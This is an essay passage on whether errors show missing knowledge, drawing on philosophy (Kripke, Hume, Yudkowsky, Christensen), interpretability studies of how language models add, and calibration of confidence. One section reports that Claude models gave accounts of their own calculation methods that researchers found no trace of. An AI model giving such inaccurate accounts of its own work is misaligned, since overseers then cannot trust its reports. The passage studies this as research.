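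A determined defender could use this reasoning to excuse every failure by finding some obstacle to blame. The Nim experiment suggests that researchers can guard against this by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it, and accepting the result if the failure remains. By this standard, GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82 is weak evidence about what the model can do, since it had to answer without working through the steps. Its errors with parentheses are stronger evidence, because some persisted in reasoning mode.

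### Which rule is the system following?

The argument from error also assumes that answers can show which rule a system is following. Saul Kripke questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and who now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A skeptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean *quus*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as

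*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the person meant the other rule rather than addition, the answer consistent with their past use is 5. Every sum they have ever done fits both rules, so the skeptic asks what fact about them makes it true that they meant addition.

Kripke has two objections to the natural reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. The first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, is that people have dispositions only for numbers small enough for them to handle. A version of quus that differs from addition only beyond that size would fit every disposition they have.

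The second objection is that people are disposed to get some sums wrong. If their dispositions determined which rule they follow, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be following a different rule and would never make a mistake. We can call an answer an error only if we already assume that the person meant addition.

A critic can always describe a language model's answers to addition problems, right and wrong together, as the correct values of some strange function that isn't addition, but could describe a person's answers the same way. A list of answers therefore can't prove whether a system has a rule for addition.

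Kripke's objection also applies to defining competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions. If "ideal" means the conditions in which the system gives correct sums, the definition assumes the rule it was supposed to identify. In practice, researchers can avoid this circularity by specifying the conditions without mentioning the answers, for example as unlimited time, a pencil and no interruptions. Kripke's skeptic can still invent a rule that fits the results, but specifying the conditions this way makes the comparison somewhat informative.

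On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution is to stop looking for such a fact. We are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with ours in enough cases, so occasional errors don't prevent a person or model from meaning addition. But this view doesn't specify how many cases are enough, and many philosophers reject it because they think there are facts about what people mean.

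### Knowledge without confidence or perfect reliability

A system that has the right rule or has stored the right fact may still be unsure of its answer. Colin Radford's *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966) describes a French Canadian, Jean, who insists he knows no English history. When pressed, he correctly says Elizabeth I died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he learned the date long ago and has forgotten learning it. Radford concludes that Jean knows the date although he isn't sure of it.

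Some philosophers reply that Jean merely has the information and doesn't know it. But people ordinarily seem to use the word "know" as Radford does. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013), Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel gave people a similar story about a nervous student in an exam. Most said that the student knew the date, but fewer than half said that she believed it. If the majority is right about the student, a model's refusal to answer doesn't prove that it doesn't know the answer. Some models that decline a factual question will answer it when told that a wrong guess won't be penalized. If their guesses are right far more often than chance, they are in much the same position as Jean.

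Schwitzgebel also argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that some questions about belief have no yes-or-no answer. He regards a belief as a cluster of dispositions, such as saying a thing when asked, acting on it and being surprised if it turns out false. Someone slowly forgetting a college acquaintance's surname may recognize it on a list for years after they can no longer recall it. At some point it becomes misleading to say simply that the person believes, or doesn't believe, that this is the name. The same could be true of a model that stores a fact but can't produce it when asked some questions.

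According to *reliabilist* theories, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process behind it yields true beliefs. It is difficult to decide what counts as the process, which philosophers call the *generality problem*. GPT-5.2 made no errors up to 126 × 126, so its answer to 126 × 119 came from a very reliable process if the process is "multiplying numbers up to 126", but from one that mostly fails if it is "multiplying numbers of any length without intermediate steps". The problem arises for people too, since an adult may be nearly perfect on the five times table but get one product in seven wrong around 7 × 8.

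A related condition is *safety*. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong when forming it in the same way. The imaginary model writes the correct answer to 127 × 82, 10,414, in 45% of its attempts and 10,314 in the rest. When it gives the right answer, it could easily have given the wrong one, so the answer is unsafe and doesn't express knowledge.

However, the safety condition can seem too strict when applied to people. Someone who hurriedly answers "56" to 7 × 8, but would have said "54" in one attempt out of ten, could easily have been wrong. Most of us would still say that this person knows what 7 × 8 is. One way to reconcile the two judgments is to separate the hurried answer from the lasting knowledge behind it, since the person would hardly ever get 7 × 8 wrong if given a minute to add up eights. We can use an error rate measured under pressure to judge how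 far to trust answers given under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence of what the person knows.

### How models add

Anthropic's researchers traced part of the computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the method for 36 + 59 has two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path treats the numbers roughly, as something near 36 plus something near 60, and estimates that the sum is near 92.
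2. The other looks only at the last digits. A part of the model that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5.
3. The two results combine. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The method works only if the estimate is close enough. If the estimate were below 90, then 85 would be closer than 95, and the model would be off by exactly ten. Most of the Qwen2.5 models' wrong products were also off by a multiple of ten, though nobody has shown that those models multiply this way.

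Both the second path and the column addition that children learn at school depend on a memorized table of sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15. The school method is general because it applies that table to numbers of any length.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also used its table outside explicit sums. The part that responds to 6 and 9 was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration of about 39 minutes to a start at minute 6. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding rather than using a list of memorized sums.

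The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small part of what the model does.

An earlier study of older and mostly smaller models, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), was less favorable to them. It looked for the parts of four models, including Llama3-8B, that produce answers to problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers did most of the calculation, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted its pattern, and the correct answer usually ended up with the highest total.

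Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a robust method or plain memorization. They found that problems the model got wrong had no fewer relevant neurons than the others, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, so a wrong answer could receive more. This kind of error differs from forgetting to carry a digit or never having memorized the answer.

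Whether a bag of heuristics amounts to a rule depends partly on how one describes it. A rough range and an exact last digit are both heuristics, yet together they determine the sum. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes work at MIT that found a more unified method, in which the models represented numbers as points on a helix and added them by rotating it. Nikankin and colleagues caution that the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Their results are two years old and don't show how the strongest current models add.

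### Errors that a model could have detected

Models can also contain the right answer while giving a wrong one, as in the research on hidden factual knowledge. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found this in three-digit addition with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They trained probes on the model's internal activity for 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write and another predicted the correct first digit, each with more than 90% accuracy.

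The second probe might have learned to do the addition itself, since the two numbers are also present in the model's activity. Sun and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the numbers were easy to read in an early layer but the probes could find the correct sum only in much later ones. They suggest that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines and the model does not fully use.

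The researchers compared the two predictions to tell whether the model was about to make an error, again with more than 90% accuracy. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on word problems. But when the researchers pointed out the suspicious steps and had the model redo them, it corrected at most 12% of its errors. The model therefore contained information that a step was wrong, but usually still couldn't get the step right.

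The people in Allwood's study also suspected some errors without correcting them. They could report their suspicions, but researchers found Gemma's errors only because they had trained a detector.

### Reports of how one adds

Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used the same parallel paths as before, and they found no sign of the procedure it described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

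People's reports of how they solve problems are not always accurate either, so an inaccurate report from a model does not by itself show that it doesn't understand what it is doing. Kirk and Ashcraft found in *Telling Stories* (2001) that adults' reports of how they solved simple arithmetic problems changed with the instructions they had received, so such reports may not reliably reflect the method used. In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries* (1998), Siegler and Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Before they reported using any shortcut, most of the children began to answer much faster, evidently because they were skipping the calculation.

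People can probably describe how they did longer calculations more accurately. Someone who works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 gets 96 first and can remember doing so. Haiku answered without writing any intermediate steps, so its task was more like recalling that 6 + 9 is 15, and few people can say how they do that.

A model's written steps do not always show how it reached its answer. According to Anthropic, a Claude model asked for the square root of 0.64 used the intermediate result it wrote down. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. But a system's false account of its method is poor evidence that it can't add.

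### Four tests

The arguments so far suggest some practical ways to find out whether a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge. None requires access to the inside of a model, so researchers can apply them to people and models alike. Here is how they might apply to two errors that really occurred:

| Test | Someone who said that 7 × 8 is 54 | A model that wrote 10,314 for 127 × 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer the same in other wordings? | Ask for 8 × 7, or the number of legs on seven spiders | Ask for 82 × 127, or put the numbers in words |
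| Can the system find and correct the error? | Mix the answer with some correct ones and ask which are wrong | Do the same in a new conversation |
| Would one wrong step explain the error? | 54 is another entry in the times table | Losing one carry gives 10,314 |
| Does the system succeed on new cases? | Ask for 17 × 8, which few people have memorized | Ask for products of long random numbers |

Someone who knows the product of two numbers should give the same answer however the question is worded. In Sato's experiments, the largest Qwen2.5 model's results depended less on the wording of the prompt than a middle-sized model's did. The form of the question can affect people too. The Spanish speakers, for example, answered 6 × 8 faster than 8 × 6.

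Rewording a question can also add a new task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to see analogies. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which is hard for models.

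Tests of self-correction need to include right answers, because a system that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would correct many of its errors but also lose its right answers. Sun and colleagues' experiment included right answers because their detector wrongly flagged 22 correct steps. With most wordings of the request, the model kept all 22. Its failure to correct most of its real errors therefore counts against it. On SaliTrap, by contrast, four models that had gone along with an impossible request usually stated the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately.

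Checking whether a single wrong step in a sound method would give the same wrong answer is more informative than measuring how far off the answer is. The answer 10,314 is within 1% of 10,414, but a system that only estimated could get equally close. And someone who understands addition perfectly can produce a wildly wrong sum by misaligning two numbers. In long multiplication, the last step of 127 × 82 is 10,160 + 254. The tens add up to 11, and anyone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 10,314. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 lost a carry, but a person who knows how to multiply could have made the same error.

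Success on new cases is the best evidence against mere memorization. A large model could in principle store all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126, but not the products of all the eight-digit pairs, which number about eight quadrillion. The leading models in *Beyond Accuracy* got more than half of products right for numbers of up to eight digits, so they must have had a method that extends well beyond their training examples.

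The same models failed with 15-digit numbers, but that alone doesn't show that they lack a method for numbers that long. A person multiplying two such numbers by hand, with a 1% chance of error in each of the 225 single-digit products, would be right only about 10% of the time (0.99²²⁵), even if they made no mistakes in adding up. The person could do much better by checking each row. If a model's accuracy also rose when it wrote out and checked each row, that would suggest it failed more because slips accumulated than because it lacked a rule.

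## What error rates imply about certainty

People who know how to add still get some sums wrong, and any new sum could be another mistake. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume concluded that nobody can be completely certain even of the sum of two small numbers. He was probably right, but extremely high confidence can still be reasonable. The rate at which people say or type wrong answers is often a poor guide to how much doubt is reasonable, because a belief such as 2 + 2 = 4 rests on far more than one calculation.

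### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people who apply them sometimes make errors.
2. To judge a result, we must therefore consider how often our reasoning has gone right and wrong before. Past experience can give only a probability.
3. The same is true of the easiest sums. Nobody is certain of the total of a long column of figures. But adding up a column consists of many additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be certain too.
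4. Our estimate of our own reliability could also be wrong, so it needs correcting by a further judgment, which needs correcting in turn, without end.
5. Each correction weakens the original belief a little, and endless weakening leaves nothing of it.

Hume supports the early steps with examples of how people behave. Merchants arrange their accounts so that errors show up, rather than relying on an accountant's skill alone. A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof with each rereading, and again when friends approve it. If the proof had made its author certain at once, these checks could not have increased the author's confidence.

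The third step is weaker than it looks. Doubt about a long total shows that something can go wrong, but the doubt about each addition may be tiny. If one addition in 10,000 goes wrong, someone who does 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of getting the correct total. People adding a column can also lose their place or forget the running total, which can't happen when adding only two numbers.

### Replies to the regress

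Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, calls the first part of the argument the Uncertainty Argument and the endless corrections the Regress Argument. He accepts the first for the sake of discussion and illustrates it with a quadratic equation. Suppose he has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, and a wrong solution would cost him $1,000. Insurance against an error is then worth $50 to him, so thinking about his own reliability is useful.

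Hume's Regress Argument requires a reasoner to ask how well he judges his own reliability, then how well he judges that, and so on. If each round multiplied his confidence by 0.95, it would fall below 50% after 14 rounds and below 1% after 90. Millican reads Hume's zero as having no opinion either way, because a zero on the modern probability scale would mean certainty that the solution was wrong, which Hume did not intend. On Millican's reading, a record of 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones gives (95 − 5)/100, or 0.9.

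Thomas Reid replied in the eighteenth century that further reflection need not lower the original probability, and D. G. C. MacNabb later revived this argument. An estimate of 95% can be too low as well as too high. Suppose Millican decides that his true reliability is equally likely to be 91% or 99%. He is now less sure of the estimate, but the chance that his solution is right is still 95%, the average of the two.

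Hume's mathematics also has a gap, because a quantity can shrink forever without approaching zero. If we take away a quarter of a number, then a ninth of what remains, then a sixteenth, and so on through the squares, the remainder approaches half the original number. The belief would disappear only if the successive doubts did not shrink fast enough.

Millican's more basic objection is that nothing obliges us to start the regress. The insurance gave him a reason to estimate his reliability, and he had a record to base the estimate on. To judge how reliable that estimate was, he would need new information, such as how accurate his earlier estimates had been. Even then, the result might change what he would pay for insurance, but probably not which solution he preferred. He adds that the argument starts from a person's record of successes and failures and ends in total doubt even if the record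 is excellent.

Hume did not give up his own beliefs either. He thought nature compels us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel", and that after a round or two the reflections become too strained to affect what we believe. He left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects he had noticed the flaw when he tried to apply it to examples. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called the argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". But according to Millican, most people who have written about it in recent decades have found it at least partly defensible.

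### Slips, impairment and the sum itself

Discussions of fallibility often run together three probabilities. Imagine a clerk who has to type the answer to 2 + 2. The first figure below is in line with the typing error rates that Panko reports, and the other two are invented:

| Quantity | Value for the clerk |
|---|---|
| Chance of typing something other than 4 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of an impairment that affects even the simplest sums | 1 in 1,000,000 |
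| Probability, on all the clerk's evidence, that 2 + 2 is not 4 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

A clerk who types 5 as the answer to 2 + 2 will usually notice the mistake and fix it, without wondering whether 5 might be correct. The clerk believed the right answer throughout, so the slip is no reason to doubt that 2 + 2 is 4.

When a single answer is the only evidence, the chance of a slip should limit confidence in it. Someone who gets 5% of products like 127 × 82 wrong, and has worked this one out only once, can reasonably be about 95% confident in the result. Someone who reads that answer and can't check it is in a similar position, as is someone who asks a language model for a product they can't work out.

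A second calculation can raise confidence well above 95%. Suppose the person does the sum again, and that two independent wrong answers would match one time in ten. The chance of two matching wrong answers is 0.05² × 0.1, or 0.025%, while the chance of two right ones is 0.95², or about 90%. If the answers match, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.03%. People have checked that 2 + 2 = 4 far more times than this, including every time someone put two things next to two others and counted them.

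Repetition gives less protection against an impairment, because the same fault can spoil every check. Let *i* be the chance of being impaired, *a* the chance that the belief is true if one is not impaired, and *b* the chance that it is true if one is. Confidence should then be

(1 − *i*)*a* + *ib*.

If *i* is one in a million, *a* is practically 1 and *b* is one half, the remaining doubt is one in two million, as in the table. The relevant *i* is also smaller than the chance of being tired, drunk or ill, because most such conditions cause errors in long calculations but not in 2 + 2.

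### Ten thousand equally sure statements

In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, proposed a test for claims of extreme confidence based on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Anyone who is 99.99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 implies that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks this might be possible for 2 + 2 = 4, which is very simple, agrees with observation and is accepted by everyone, but he doubts that it is possible for "53 is a prime number".

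Yudkowsky calculates that a test of a million statements would take about a year, at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He speaks of a hundred human lifetimes for a trillion statements, but at the same rate they would take about 950,000 years.

His example of how such a series goes wrong is a 2006 chat that de Blanc (2008) published in a reply, a blog post also titled *Infinite Certainty*. Peter de Blanc's friend agreed to pay $100 if 7 turned out not to be prime. The friend accepted the same bet on 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, turned down 27, and kept correctly accepting primes and refusing other numbers up to 49, but then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

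This is a good example of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the friend should have been less sure about 7. By the time the bets reached 51, the friend was probably checking less carefully. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that 53 is easy to check. Its square root is less than 8, so if it were not prime it would be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and it isn't divisible by any of them. Someone who has just done those four checks has better evidence that 53 is prime than someone relying on a general feel for primes.

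Stuart Armstrong, another reader, objected that a person can be very sure of one statement without being able to think of a million others that are equally certain. He called this an "unavailability problem". A person can run out of good examples, or include some that are less certain than the first. The test therefore measures both how well people judge a statement and how well they find others like it.

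A third reader argued that no kind of statement can be perfectly reliable, because anyone who makes enough of them will eventually mistype a number or leave out a "not". This is true of the sentences a person produces, but such slips don't show that the person's beliefs are wrong. Someone who writes "53 is not prime" by accident still believes that it is prime.

Other replies gave examples where confidence above 99.99% is clearly reasonable. One reader considered the claim that lightning will not strike every person on Earth tomorrow. If the chance of that were as high as 1 in 10,000 per day, it should have happened three or four times in the past century. A lottery is a simpler example. If exactly one of a million tickets wins, someone who says of each ticket that it will lose makes a million statements with 99.9999% confidence and is wrong once. These statements are not independent, as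 Yudkowsky's test requires, but they show that a person can be well calibrated at that level without superhuman reliability.

The disagreement is over which other statements belong in the series with "53 is prime". This is a form of the generality problem that reliabilists face. If the series includes every number that someone feels sure is prime, errors will be fairly common. If it includes only numbers below 100 that the person has carefully divided by 2, 3, 5 and 7, errors should be far rarer. The test is still useful because people have to say what the series is before they claim such a high probability.

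### Why not 100%?

Yudkowsky rejects complete certainty at any level of care. His reason is partly mathematical. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [ P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*) ].

If P(*H*) is 1, then P(not *H*) is 0, so the second term in the denominator of Bayes' rule disappears and the updated probability of *H* is 1 for any evidence that *H* allows. Someone who assigns a probability of 1 can therefore never revise it by this rule, while strong enough evidence could still change the mind of someone who assigns 99.9999%.

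Yudkowsky is confident that 2 + 2 is always exactly 4, but he accepts that he could be mistaken in thinking so. That possibility doesn't mean that 2 + 2 is only roughly 4, or is 4 only most of the time.

Several readers replied that some things must have a probability of 1. One suggestion was the law of non-contradiction, which holds that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Probability theory depends on this law, so it is unclear what it would mean to doubt it by a millionth. Another was that the probability of *A* given *A* is 1 by definition. Yudkowsky at first admitted that this case gave him the most trouble, but later answered that it is a ratio of two probabilities, P(*A*)/P(*A*), and does not require anyone to be certain of any particular claim. A reader then objected that such ratios obey the same axioms as other probabilities.

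Yudkowsky's *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, which *[SEQ RERUN] How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* dates to September 2007, describes evidence that would change his mind. He imagines getting up one morning, putting two earplugs next to two others, and finding three on the table, although none has disappeared. He also sees three when he pictures two things joining two others, and a calculator and Google both give 3 for 2 + 2. He would then conclude that his memory was at fault, perhaps because some neurological accident had raised all the sums he remembered by one.

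He argues that the same kinds of evidence now support 2 + 2 = 4, namely what he observes, what he can picture and what other people agree on. If no evidence could change his belief, it would not depend on the evidence he has.

But the story describes how someone could come to believe that 2 + 2 = 3, which is not a reason to doubt now that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky himself says he can't conceive of a situation in which 2 + 2 = 4 would be false. One reader of *Infinite Certainty* suggested that a person could be completely certain of something today and still expect that some future experience might confuse them into doubting it. The same reader acknowledged that the confusion might already have happened, so the argument still depends on the chance of being impaired.

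### Doubting a correct proof

In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem of logic and checked the proof several times. He is extremely confident, but would not bet his house against a nickel that it is right. On a $400,000 house, that bet makes sense only if the chance of an error is below one in eight million, and he has made too many mistakes balancing his checkbook to claim his chance of error is that low.

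His argument uses a second statement, M: T is false, and he came to believe it because of a cognitive mistake. If M is true, T is false, so he must think T at least as likely to be false as M is to be true. If he has any doubt about his own reasoning on this occasion, he must therefore also doubt the theorem.

Christensen can't dismiss the doubt by replying that a proof of T is also a proof that M is false. He shows this by adding a friend called Jocko, who has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who drink it, and they notice nothing except sweaty palms. Christensen has just had coffee with Jocko, and his palms are sweaty. He would be foolish to remain certain of T, even if he happened to be among the 1% who are immune and his proof was perfect. If the reply worked in the ordinary case, it would also work here, so it fails in both.

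Christensen argues that even a reasoner who never makes a logical error should not be certain of a theorem if she has only moderate confidence in her ability to recognize theorems. If she may be certain of one theorem, she may be certain of 10,000 others in the same way, and could conclude that she had got 10,000 in a row right. She would then have to believe that she was either extraordinarily good or extraordinarily lucky, without having checked any answer independently. Christensen compares this to testing a car's fuel gauge by reading the fuel level from the gauge and noting that the two agree.

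He extends the doubt even to "everything is self-identical", arguing that some drug or demon might make a falsehood seem obvious. This last step depends on a far more remote possibility than a checkbook error. It may rule out absolute certainty, but it doesn't justify enough doubt to affect any ordinary decision.

The result is awkward for probability theory, which normally gives every truth of logic a probability of 1. Christensen describes a conflict between three ideals: respecting logic, following the evidence, and keeping one's beliefs in line with one's view of one's own reliability. A person who might be wrong about the logical truth T must either ignore that possibility by being certain of T or fail to respect logic by being less than certain. The possibility of error therefore means that the person falls short of an ideal, which is the version of Murphy's law in his title.

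Christensen doesn't conclude that we should abandon any of the three ideals. Ideals can conflict and still be ideals, as when scientists want a theory that is simple and also fits the data. But he sees no easy way to express the conflict in a formula. In standard probability theory, T keeps a probability of 1 whatever one learns about Jocko's coffee. Part of the trouble is that such models describe perfect reasoners, who, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, don't need to reason to learn what follows from what they know.

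It is also hard to say how much weight self-doubt should have against direct evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw someone close up and then learns that witnesses tend to be overconfident, especially under stress. The witness should probably become less sure, but there is no obvious rule for how much. An error rate is most useful when it comes from the same task under the same conditions.

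### How many correct answers it takes

The upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate after *n* correct answers comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing each of *n* independent questions. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

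For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true error rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

| Claimed limit on the error rate | Correct answers needed in a row | Time at four seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 33 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 140 days without a break |

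A single error raises the number of answers needed to put the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. No error-free record, however long, brings the limit down to zero. Christensen makes the same point without the formula by noting that someone can reason flawlessly up to a certain moment and then make a mistake.

The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit on the error rate, not a best estimate. Someone who began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely would put the chance of an error on the next question at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* correct answers. After 30,000 correct answers, that is about 1 in 30,000, a third of the upper limit.

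The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of those the claim is about. In Sato's test, GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. For a random sample of that size, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1 in 5,300. But the questions covered every product in that range and none beyond it, so the result was no evidence about larger numbers, and GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong.

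The trials also have to be independent, and the conditions have to stay the same. Asking a model for 2 + 2 30,000 times counts as one trial if greedy decoding returns the same output every time. A person who answered questions for 33 hours would be exhausted long before the end. An answer key that is wrong once in 1,000 questions would produce about 30 apparent errors in 30,000 answers from a perfect system.

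People can reasonably claim a very low error rate without measuring it directly if they combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose two checks each miss one error in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 clean trials per check, or 6,000 in all. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same error one time in a million, a rate that would take three million clean trials to show directly. But the independence also needs evidence, because even a small correlation between the checks' failures would make joint misses far more common.

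### Are people right when they are nearly certain?

People who feel nearly certain are wrong much more often than they think. In one experiment in *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977), people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which implies 99% accuracy, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right about 85% to 90% of the time.

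Misunderstanding the scale doesn't seem to explain this, because people remained overconfident after a lecture on what odds mean. They were also willing to stake money on their answers, so few of them can have been joking or careless, as some people are in opinion polls.

These results show that feeling certain, or stating extreme odds, is weak evidence of a tiny error rate. They do not show that people are wrong 10% of the time about 2 + 2. Few people know the death rates from various diseases, and those who gave extreme odds had probably relied on an impression, such as how often they had heard of each cause. Yudkowsky left such experiments out of his essay because he had seen people use them to dismiss the confidence of anyone they disagreed with but forget them when judging their own.

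### Are models right when they are nearly certain?

Language models can also be wrong when they seem certain, such as when they give the same answer every time. In Opper's car wash test, 33 of the 38 models that gave the same answer in all ten runs were wrong. The question became famous because models fail it, so consistent errors must be far rarer on ordinary easy questions. But the test shows that a model's consistency can't be used as a measure of its accuracy. Agreement between different models is better evidence, though Kohli's nine models were sometimes unanimously wrong.

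A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, and this can differ from how consistently it answers. If one of the top five models in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions had claimed 99.9% confidence in every answer, its error rate of 2% to 4% would have been 20 to 40 times the 0.1% implied by that claim. To be well calibrated, it would have to claim 99.9% confidence only on questions it answered far more reliably, such as short written sums, and express more doubt about counting objects in pictures.

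Confirming that a model's claims of 99.99% confidence are justified would take about 30,000 such claims, all correct, and an almost perfect answer key.
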